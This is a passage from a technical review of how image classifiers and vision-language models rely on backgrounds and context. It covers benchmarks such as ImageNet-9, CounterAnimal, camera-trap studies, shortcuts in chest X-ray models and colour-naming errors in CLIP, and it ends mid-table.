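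The arithmetic of the last layer suggests why. Suppose that every class's weights have length 1 and that a background adds β times the weights of its own class b to the image's final vector. The score of b then rises by β, and the score of the object's class o rises by β times the cosine of the angle between them. The advantage that the background gives its own class is

$$\beta - \beta\,(u_o \cdot u_b) = \beta D_{ob}$$

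The harm is thus exactly proportional to the distance on this scale. Real backgrounds don't contribute so neatly, but the calculation shows why distances taken from classifiers can predict classification errors better than distances taken from a dictionary. It also makes the regular decline less surprising. The experiment also shows how large the effect is and that it occurs in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

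### Pairings that most classifiers find hard

Benchmark developers must still choose which backgrounds to use. Random choices may miss the worst cases, and the search in ImageNet-9 found a different worst background for each image and model. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether the same set of background pairings would be difficult for many classifiers.

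Li's test used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of annotated everyday photographs. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 classifiers into two halves with similar ImageNet accuracy, used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, and tested the other half on that pairing. Li then compared the results with those for 200 random pairings, which contain the same objects and backgrounds equally often and differ only in how they combine them.

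The lowest of 40,320 scores will be low partly by luck. On the photographs used for the search, the hardest pairing reduced the second half's accuracy by 7.4 points, but after allowing for the search, Li could be confident only of a drop of at least 1.3 points. The convincing evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, on which accuracy fell from 50.3% with random pairings to 43.7% with the hardest one. The lower bound on this 6.6-point drop was 4.2 points, above the 3-point threshold Li had set in advance. On a further 1,600 photographs, accuracy fell by 7.1 points.

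Li also checked the effect of pasting by putting each object back onto its own background, and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On the new photographs, pasting alone changed the count by more than this for six of the 20 test classifiers, but including them made little difference to the drop.

Most of the difficulty came from two combinations. Accuracy fell by 22.9 points for airplanes in front of buildings and by 13.9 points for trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points on new photographs, with lower bounds below 1 point. The other six combinations were cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, cats on grass, horses on snow and trains on trees. Accuracy on cars was slightly higher on clouds than on their random backgrounds, because the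 search minimises the total over all eight objects.

The hardest backgrounds aren't always the rarest ones in COCO. Sea is a hard background for trucks and appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but buildings are a hard background for airplanes and appear in 37% of its airplane photographs. However, COCO isn't the classifiers' training data, and Li's backgrounds are square crops filled almost entirely with one material. A building in Li's images is therefore a wall that fills the frame, while one in a COCO photograph may be a distant terminal.

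The number of ImageNet classes each label covers also matters, but it explains only part of the pattern. A classifier's score for "dog" is the total probability of 118 classes, and no background changed accuracy on dogs by much. "Airplane" corresponds to one class, but so does "train", which lost less than 4 points of accuracy on any background compared with plain grey.

Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy generally lost more points. The hardest pairing did not reverse any of the reliable differences between classifiers, so it mostly measures the size of each classifier's weakness. Relative to the average of all 64 combinations, fifteen test classifiers trained only on standard ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, while five trained with additional data lost 4.6. Similarly, larger pre-training datasets usually improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

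### Reading a background and being misled by it

Comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks often conflate how well a network can use the background alone with how often the background makes it misclassify an object. Accuracy on images with the object removed measures the first, and the drop in accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds measures the second. A network can classify well from the background alone and still recognize objects on mismatched backgrounds.

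A network can predict the usual label more confidently from the background alone than another network does, yet be misled less by a wrong background. Suppose the object contributes 6 to one network's log-odds and the background contributes 3, while in a second network they contribute 2 and 2.5. With the object hidden, the first network gives the label that usually goes with the background a probability of 0.95, and the second gives it 0.92. When the background favours a wrong label, the first network's log-odds for the correct label are 6 − 3 = 3, so it still classifies the image correctly. The second network's are 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it misclassifies the image.

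Among the five networks trained on ImageNet-9's nine classes, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% for the least accurate network to 45.7% for the most accurate. The accuracy gap between images with matching and random backgrounds fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points. Better networks made better use of both the background and the object, but their use of the object improved faster.

### Do transformers depend on backgrounds more?

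The available comparisons don't support a general claim that they do. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) covered either the inside or the outside of the object's bounding box and reported normalised top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring answers.

| Network | Whole image | Inside the box only | Outside the box only |
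|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B32 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-L32 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 31.1 |
| ViT-L16 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| MobileNetv2 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 15.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The four vision transformers, at the top of the table, extracted much more information from the background than the four convolutional networks did. Yet they lost only 3.4 to 5.4 points when the background was removed, compared with 7.0 to 9.3 for the convolutional networks. Researchers who reported only the last column could therefore conclude that transformers depend more on backgrounds, whereas the middle column alone would suggest the opposite.

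Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a rectangular box also contains some background around the object. Transformers may use these remnants better, which would inflate their results in the middle column. The last column has another problem, because the test images came from ImageNet's training set and a network might remember a particular photograph's background as well as recognise the kind of scene. Neither test placed the object in a misleading scene.

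The advantage on empty scenes may not be specific to transformers. BEiT and ConvNeXt models did best on the scenes from ImageNet-OOC1k, while older convolutional networks and CLIP did worse. BEiT is a transformer, but ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

ImageNet-9 includes images with misleading backgrounds. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) used it to compare a large vision transformer, ViT L-16, with a large convolutional network from the BiT family. Both models were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. They took the ResNet-50 results from earlier work.

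| Network | Matching background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L-16 | 88.49% | 81.68% | 6.81 points |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 81.19% | 76.62% | 4.57 points |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |

Paul and Chen conclude that the transformer is more robust to background changes than BiT. It was 5 points more accurate on random backgrounds, but BiT's accuracy fell less when the background stopped matching the object, which is what the gap measures. On a separate challenge score for ImageNet-9, ResNet-50 scored highest at 22.3%, with the transformer at 20.0% and BiT at 3.8%. Each network therefore ranks first on one of these three measures. The half-point difference in gap between the transformer and ResNet-50 is also too small to mean much, since Xiao and colleagues' preprint reports a gap of 6.0 points for ResNet-50 instead of 7.3.

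In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or the background instead of pasting objects onto new backgrounds. They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes for which they had collected outlines. They replaced only each model's final classifier, and every model reached at least about 90% accuracy on clean images.

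Some models tolerate noise better than others, so a simple difference in accuracy would be hard to compare. With a_fg for accuracy when the noise is on the object, a_bg for accuracy when it is on the background, and ā for their average, relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\; 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. If noise on the object reduces accuracy to 60% and noise on the background reduces it to 80%, the average is 70% and the sensitivity is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Positive values mean that noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background does, and the maximum is 1.

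At low noise levels, transformers were sometimes more sensitive than ResNets to the background relative to the foreground. As the noise increased, this relative sensitivity fell in transformers but stayed roughly constant in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift attention away from damaged regions, but the experiment measured accuracy, so it can't confirm that explanation.

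Training affected the results at least as much as architecture did. DeiT, a transformer trained on standard ImageNet with heavily altered copies of the images, had much lower values than the standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. The lowest values came from adversarially trained ResNets, which are trained to resist tiny image changes designed to cause errors. Birds and ships also had low values across models, and noise on the background often hurt their recognition more than noise on the object. Because noise destroys evidence without pointing to another class, these results show how much a model needs the background but don't show how easily a wrong background would cause errors.

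Li's results allow a comparison between transformers and convolutional networks of similar ImageNet accuracy under misleading backgrounds, though the study wasn't designed for it. On the hardest pairing of new photographs, the transformer CaiT-XXS24 (78.4% accuracy) lost 7.7 points, and the convolutional FBNetV3-D (78.7%) lost 6.6. Among networks with 82.6% accuracy, the transformer XCiT-S24 lost less (3.2 points) than the convolutional ReXNet-R (7.7). The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons, so Li's data don't show a clear advantage for either type.

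In *ImageNet-BG* (2025), Piekarek and Szyc pasted ImageNet objects onto real scenes, textures and plain backgrounds and tested a range of popular models. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, was the most robust and declined by 6.4% on real backgrounds. AlexNet, a much older convolutional network, fell from 58.1% to 32.7%. This spread within convolutional networks is far larger than any difference between types in the studies above. Piekarek and Szyc attribute the difficulty of certain classes more to the training data than to the architecture. They measured declines relative to the original photographs, so their figures include the effect of pasting.

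The way a model turns an image into a label can also matter. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 with a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2, a network designed to generate images from text. The diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, has the network predict that noise once for each candidate label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest prediction error. OpenCLIP encodes the photograph with a vision transformer and chooses the label whose text encoding matches best. Both models use the same text encoder, so differences in how they process the labels can't explain the result.

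The test images came from ImageNet-B, in which image generators replace the background while the object stays in place. Some new backgrounds follow a description of the original image, and others have a conflicting colour or texture. Fathi and colleagues used 20 classes and added a version with no background. The diffusion classifier's accuracy dropped far more than OpenCLIP's when the background changed, probably because its score adds up errors over the whole image. A background that doesn't fit the correct label therefore counts against that label even if the object fits. OpenCLIP, the vision transformer, depended less on the background, but the two models differ in training and scoring as well as architecture.

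## Failures on unedited photographs and medical images

Researchers can paste objects onto new scenes to change the background and little else, but the resulting pictures are artificial. Unedited photographs show how classifiers perform under realistic conditions, although photographs from different places differ in more than their backgrounds. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, lists what can vary between wildlife cameras independently of the species: vegetation, infrared lighting, camera placement, obstructions, the animals' posture and the mix of species in the region. Any of these can lower accuracy, so a drop at a new site doesn't by itself demonstrate a background shortcut.

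### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each one photographs every animal against almost the same background, so a network can learn which species usually visit which spot. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to distinguish 15 kinds of animal at ten locations, then tested it on images from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations.

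| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Animal cropped out of the image | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping away most of the background halved the gap in error between new and familiar locations, which suggests that the background contributed to it. But cropping also enlarges the animal, because the network resizes every input to 299 by 299 pixels. The larger animal probably explains why the error more than halved even at familiar locations, where the background should have been useful. The gap didn't shrink as a ratio, since the network made 2.2 times as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones with whole images, and 2.4 times as many with crops.

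The cameras take up to five pictures in a row, about a second apart. When Beery and colleagues counted a sequence as correct if the network recognised the animal in at least one frame, the whole-image error at new locations fell from 41.0% to 28.7%. The frames in a sequence share a background, so some errors must also depend on things that change within seconds, such as pose, blur or distance. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

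Later studies also found drops in accuracy, though their size varies widely. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of AI for camera traps, describes a comparison in which six models lost about a quarter of their accuracy at unseen cameras. It also describes a transfer between continents that eliminated almost all accuracy. Accuracy also declines at familiar sites as the vegetation changes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on new sites doesn't match ecologists' needs, and studies recognition over time instead.

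The exceptions in the review are models trained on images from many places. Some of these models passed field checks at hundreds of unseen stations, while a detector trained at a single location did no better than chance at one new site. The review attributes much of the drop to models learning the scenery. The success of broad training data fits that explanation, but such data also vary more in lighting, posture and camera.

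Many current systems crop out most of the background before they classify the animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes DeepFaune, a French system for European wildlife. Its detector finds the animal, and a vision transformer built on DINOv2 classifies only the cropped image. *DeepFaune New England* presents a model for northeastern North America that also classifies crops. It reached 97% accuracy for 24 groups of animals on images outside its training sample. Even so, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing such models at unseen sites before relying on them.

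Vision transformers encode the scene in camera-trap images, but they can still separate species. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) grouped images by the similarity of their vectors. One group of wolf pictures consisted of snowy scenes from 31 camera locations, so the vectors contained information about the snow. Yet the groups almost always contained a single species, with a purity of at least 98.1%.

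### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a benchmark that compares kinds of background instead of the places compared in camera-trap studies. It uses photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing website, and is designed for CLIP models, which can classify images without further training. The models compare each photograph with "A photo of" followed by each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names and choose the closest match.

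The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal, removed unclear or mislabelled ones, and sorted the rest by hand according to background, such as snow, grass, water or sky. For each animal, they measured accuracy on each background using one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M collection. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became that animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The final dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

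The table shows accuracy for that model and a selection of others. The number after the slash in a transformer's name is the width of its patches in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
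| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The first row probably overstates the effect, because choosing the best and worst backgrounds by one model's accuracy partly reflects chance and that model's particular weaknesses. CLIP models with the same architecture but other training data still showed large drops, of 22 to 24 points, so the groups capture something that is difficult for CLIP models in general.

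Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in larger models and in models trained on carefully filtered datasets such as DataComp-1B. More data alone helped little. Training ViT-B/16 on the two-billion-image LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

The researchers also conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. Among models with about 85% accuracy on the easy photographs, accuracy drops by 10.0 points for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and by 15.1 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The comparison isn't neutral, because the researchers built the benchmark to expose CLIP's weaknesses and used a CLIP model to choose the groups. Groups chosen with an ImageNet network might have favoured CLIP.

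The size of the drop also depends on how many errors a model makes on the easy photographs. In every row of the table, the error rate on hard photographs is between 1.6 and 2.0 times the rate on easy ones, and the larger CLIP models don't have lower ratios than the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold under effective robustness, a measure that adjusts for accuracy on the easy photographs.

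### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. A flamingo in the sky is flying, for example, so its pose differs from that of a flamingo standing in water. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation network to divide each photograph into regions, then kept one region, cropped the image around it and filled the rest with grey. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

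More than half of the gap remained when CLIP was given only the animal. The other 6.5 points can't be attributed to the background alone, because cropping also enlarges the animal. The researchers used the correct label to choose which region to keep, in order to measure the best possible result. A method that didn't need the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), of IIIT Hyderabad and Adobe Research, object more generally to using accuracy to measure reliance on the background. In their examples, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by relying on the surrounding water, and misclassified a jaguar as a cheetah although it was using the animal itself. Researchers looking only at accuracy would count the first case as a success and could blame the second on the background.

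Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), estimates which parts of an image CLIP used:

1. A clustering algorithm groups the patch tokens by similarity, so that water might form one cluster and the bird's body another.
2. For one cluster at a time, CCI masks the attention scores towards its patches in every layer and head, so no other token can draw on those patches.
3. CCI compares the image's final vector with the text for a label, before and after the block. The more the similarity falls, the more important the cluster.

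If s is the original cosine similarity and s_k is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

This is stronger evidence than attention weights, because it comes from a change inside the network. The block starts in the first layer, so it removes the patches' original content as well as anything that tokens at those positions would have stored in later layers. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels that CCI ranked highest with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than it did with the rankings from any other method they tested.

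To sort CLIP's errors, they made a CCI map for each wrong label CLIP chose and compared it with masks of the animal and the background. If the map overlapped more with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the chosen and correct classes looked alike.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones, while confusion between similar-looking classes accounted for 60.4% of errors overall. Background-driven errors thus affected about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. This 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

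This is much less than the share that disappeared when Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds. The two studies used different models, and Agarwal and colleagues' method of sorting errors may also miss some of the background's influence. Suppose the animal in a photograph adds 5.0 to the score for "jaguar" and 4.8 to the score for "cheetah", and dry grass adds 0.5 to "cheetah". The model predicts "cheetah", with a score of 5.3 against 5.0 for "jaguar". The animal contributes about 90% of the winning score, so the error would count as a confusion between similar animals, although the model would have been right without the grass.

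The sorting can also miss errors caused by the lack of a helpful background. If CLIP needs snow to recognise a blurry polar bear, it may fail on grass without using the grass as evidence for another animal. The figures from Agarwal and colleagues therefore show that wrong backgrounds rarely supply most of the evidence for a wrong answer, but the same animals might still have been easier to recognise on their easy backgrounds.

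Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled benchmark, COVAR, by using an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.8 points of accuracy compared with the original images, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The background-driven share of errors rose to 15.6%. In a user study reported in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, participants rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, so damage to the objects probably explains little of the loss.

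Further edits changed the objects' size or the viewpoint. Each roughly halved the accuracy of OpenAI's version of ViT-B/16, from 52.2% to 25.0% for size and 26.1% for viewpoint. Changing the size raised the background-driven share of errors to 33.9%, whereas changing the viewpoint left it at 16.8%. A change in viewpoint can therefore greatly reduce accuracy with little extra reliance on the background. The result for size is harder to interpret because a small object covers few patches, so a cluster that includes it may be mostly background.

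### Chest X-rays

In a chest X-ray, the closest equivalent of the background is everything outside the lungs, including text, image borders and the patient's position. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained convolutional networks on data like that used for several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive images came from a collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. An image's source therefore determined its label, so a network could predict the label from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

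The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from a hospital system in Spain. Simpler models had a similar drop. The drop didn't disappear when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling doesn't seem to explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues then changed the suspected cues directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, multiplying its odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These tests used individual images, so they show that the networks could depend heavily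 on such cues but not how often they did.

Good results at another hospital don't rule out shortcuts either, because some cues are present at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and each of these may be related to the diagnosis. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a later paper also on COVID-19, includes a test at an outside hospital but no tests that mask markers, borders or regions outside the lungs.

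Shortcuts can also arise when all the data come from one collection. *Mask of truth* (2024) covered the lungs with a rectangle in images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Models trained and tested on what remained still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on full images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible.

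The COVID-19 data were close to a worst case, and models can perform much better in ordinary transfers between hospitals. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, vision transformers and convolutional networks lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUROC on two external datasets.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on images from the American hospital that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative cases. They tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.803 on the eight findings it shared with the Stanford data, but rose from 0.817 to 0.886 on ten findings in Hanoi. The rise may reflect better labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software extracted the training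 hospital's labels from written reports.

The transformer reports a disease when its score exceeds a cut-off, and these cut-offs transferred less well. At Stanford it missed all 121 cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs. Such failures needn't involve the background, because different equipment or patients can lower all of a model's scores so that none reaches the cut-off, even if the model still ranks the images correctly.

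Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether attribution maps could identify individual errors. They divided the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the ratio is 1.5. For diseases that the transformer reported, this ratio barely separated correct from incorrect reports. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites when the maps came from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. The amount by which the model's score exceeded the cut-off was a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.66 at the training hospital. An attribution map centred on the chest is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

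Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a shortcut inside a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary photographs. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one of the model's attention heads favoured the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, over the centre. When they replaced the corner with realistic tissue, attention to the lungs in these images increased by a factor of 1.52, so the text had influenced where the head attended.

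They then switched off the same head in a version of the network trained to make diagnoses from X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three suspect heads together, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information from the text. But the results would look the same if the classifier didn't use the text at all. Replacing the text and measuring the change in the diagnosis, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, would help distinguish these explanations.

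## Colour errors caused by the surrounding scene

Colour is convenient for testing how the surroundings affect a model, because researchers can recolour an object or its background without changing any shapes. But a wrong colour name can have several causes. If a model labels a white car in front of a brick wall "red", it has probably used the wall's colour. If it labels a green banana "yellow", it may have used the colour bananas usually have. If it labels a grey car in deep shadow "black", it has failed to account for the shadow.

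Of these errors, only naming the wall's colour is plainly a background shortcut. The mistake about the banana could happen against a blank background. The mistake about the shadow may even come from using the surroundings too little, because they often provide the best evidence of the light's brightness and colour.

### Answers that follow the background

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, looked for this error in multimodal language models. In these models, a vision transformer turns the image into patch tokens, a small network converts the tokens into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model answers questions about the image. The researchers drew objects or characters small enough to fit inside a single patch, then asked the models what each one was, what colour it was and how many there were. The test used only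 70 images: 30 with objects, 20 with characters on white, and 20 with characters on a coloured background.

A single patch can carry the colour of its contents. The model identified six objects correctly, and for five of them it also got the colour and the number right. But accuracy on colour fell sharply when a character and its background had different colours, and the wrong answers tended to be the background's colour. This may be partly because the background fills more of the patch than the character does. If a character's strokes cover a fifth of a 16-by-16-pixel patch, about 51 pixels have the character's colour and 205 have the background's, and one token has to represent them all.

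The area outside the patch also affected the model's answer. Fan and colleagues examined one image in which the model correctly called the digit 9 "green". At every layer, they compared the digit's token with the vector of every word in the language model's vocabulary, and none of the closest words related to green. When they recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green", but when they recoloured the surroundings instead, the answer changed to match.

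The recolouring is stronger evidence than the list of closest words, since a token can contain information about a colour without resembling the word for it. However, this is a single image from a small benchmark. The error may also arise after the vision transformer, in the language model, where Fan and colleagues observed that processing can make colour answers depend more on context. An ordinary classifier has no language model and can often identify an object without determining which colour belongs to which part of the image.

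*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) reports a much larger test on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. The researchers generated 440,000 images of simple shapes, such as triangles and circles, on plain backgrounds. CLIP had to complete "The color of the object is" or "The color of the background is" with one of 11 colour names. The table shows how often it named the colour of the wrong part.

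| Shape | Background | Asked about the shape, named the background's colour | Asked about the background, named the shape's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| Black, white or grey | Coloured | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| Coloured | Black, white or grey | 4.6% | 93.2% |
| Black, white or grey | Black, white or grey | 24.9% | 28.7% |

CLIP's answers mostly favoured colours such as red or blue over black, white and grey, wherever they appeared, so the 99.8% alone doesn't show an extreme background shortcut. When the shape was coloured and the background wasn't, CLIP made the opposite mistake almost as often. When both were coloured, it mistook one's colour for the other's about equally often in either direction. Arias and colleagues suggest that CLIP doesn't treat black, white and grey as colours because they are so common as image backgrounds, but did not test this.

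CLIP did much worse on letters. Arias and colleagues also showed it colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters, and asked for the font's colour. On a white background it was right 16.7% of the time and usually gave the colour the word spelled out. On coloured backgrounds it was right only 2.4% of the time, and 38.0% of its answers named the background's colour. Letters are therefore an unusually hard test, because CLIP tends to read them and because their strokes are thin, so the errors that Fan and colleagues found with characters may be less common with solid objects.

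### Colours taken from another object

A model can also give an object the colour of something else in the picture for reasons that have little to do with the background. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on white and tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of one of them. With a single item, CLIP chose correctly among five colours 92.9% of the time. With two, it was right 1.1% of the time and chose the other item's colour 93.2% of the time, for example labelling a lemon purple when it appeared with an eggplant.

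A model that simply couldn't match colours to items would be right about half the time, so CLIP's errors must have another cause. Yamada and colleagues call it concept association bias and propose that CLIP treats the image and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour. Adding "purple" also accounts for part of the eggplant, because CLIP associates purple with eggplants, so "purple lemon" matches the picture better than "yellow lemon".

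If this explanation is correct, the bias should disappear when the colours are unnatural, since eggplants, for example, have no special link with the word "green". To test this, Yamada and colleagues generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. CLIP named the correct colour 43.6% of the time and the other item's colour 51.7% of the time, close to choosing at random between the two. Changing the items' positions or relative sizes in the original pictures made little difference.

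When the question concerns the lemon, the eggplant is technically part of the background, but CLIP's errors depended on what the neighbouring object was. A model that simply copied the colour of the surroundings would copy an unusual colour as readily as a typical one, and would probably be affected more by a large neighbour than a small one.

How a model learns to connect images with text seems to matter more than its image encoder. CLIP versions with vision transformers had the same bias as convolutional ones. OFA, which learned only by generating text one token at a time, named the other item's colour 7.8% of the time and the correct one 85.5% of the time. All these models are several years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the error is in current ones.

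The bias also occurs in ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and attributed about half to this bias. In one, CLIP called a banana "black" in a picture that also contained black-and-white portraits. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could easily mistake the error for a background shortcut.

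There is less evidence about models naming an object's usual colour. Yamada and colleagues added a small transformer to CLIP and trained it on VQA-v2 while keeping CLIP fixed. On the unnaturally coloured items, about 71% of the model's answers named neither of the two colours in the picture. They take this as a sign that the model had learned which colours objects usually have. However, about 55% of its answers also named neither colour when the items had their natural colours, where the usual colour would have been correct. Most of these errors must therefore have another cause.

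*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that an object's identity matters. The models it tested gave identical colours different names depending on the object. People do this too, for instance when they call orange hair "red", so it isn't always a mistake.

### What probes find inside the network

The tests so far score a model's answers, which also depend on how it handles the question. Linear probing avoids this by training a simple linear classifier to predict a property, here colour, from a frozen network's output.

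*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) trained such probes on eleven vision transformers, using photographs from MegaCOIN, a collection labelled by people with the colours of the main object and the background. It trained one probe per network for the object's colour and another for the background's, then compared their accuracy on 7,744 images. The accuracy figures give every colour equal weight, so common colours don't dominate.

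Networks trained to match images with text, including CLIP, had the largest gap, with probes 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the object's colour than for the background's. The gap was 7 to 11 points for networks trained on class labels and for DINOv2, and 0 and 2 points for two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoders also had the most accurate probes for background colour. Igali and Shamoi conclude that masked autoencoders represent colour across the whole scene, while training with text ties colour more closely to the object.

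That conclusion is plausible, but the gap could also have other causes. The networks differ in size and training data as well as training task. The researchers also averaged the tokens of all patches for the masked autoencoders but used the class token for the networks trained on class labels. An average gives most weight to whatever fills most of the picture, often the background, so the averaging alone could have narrowed the gap.

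The probes could also have predicted an object's colour from its identity. If most school buses in the collection are yellow, a probe can predict yellow from features that identify a school bus, even if the network doesn't encode the bus's colour. Training on text or class labels makes a network good at recognising objects, so this could have widened the gap for the networks where it was largest.

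Results on simpler images make this more likely. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, trained probes on pictures of coloured polygons, whose shape shouldn't reveal their colour. Here the background's colour was easier to predict for every network:

| Network | Polygon's colour | Background's colour |
|---|---|---|
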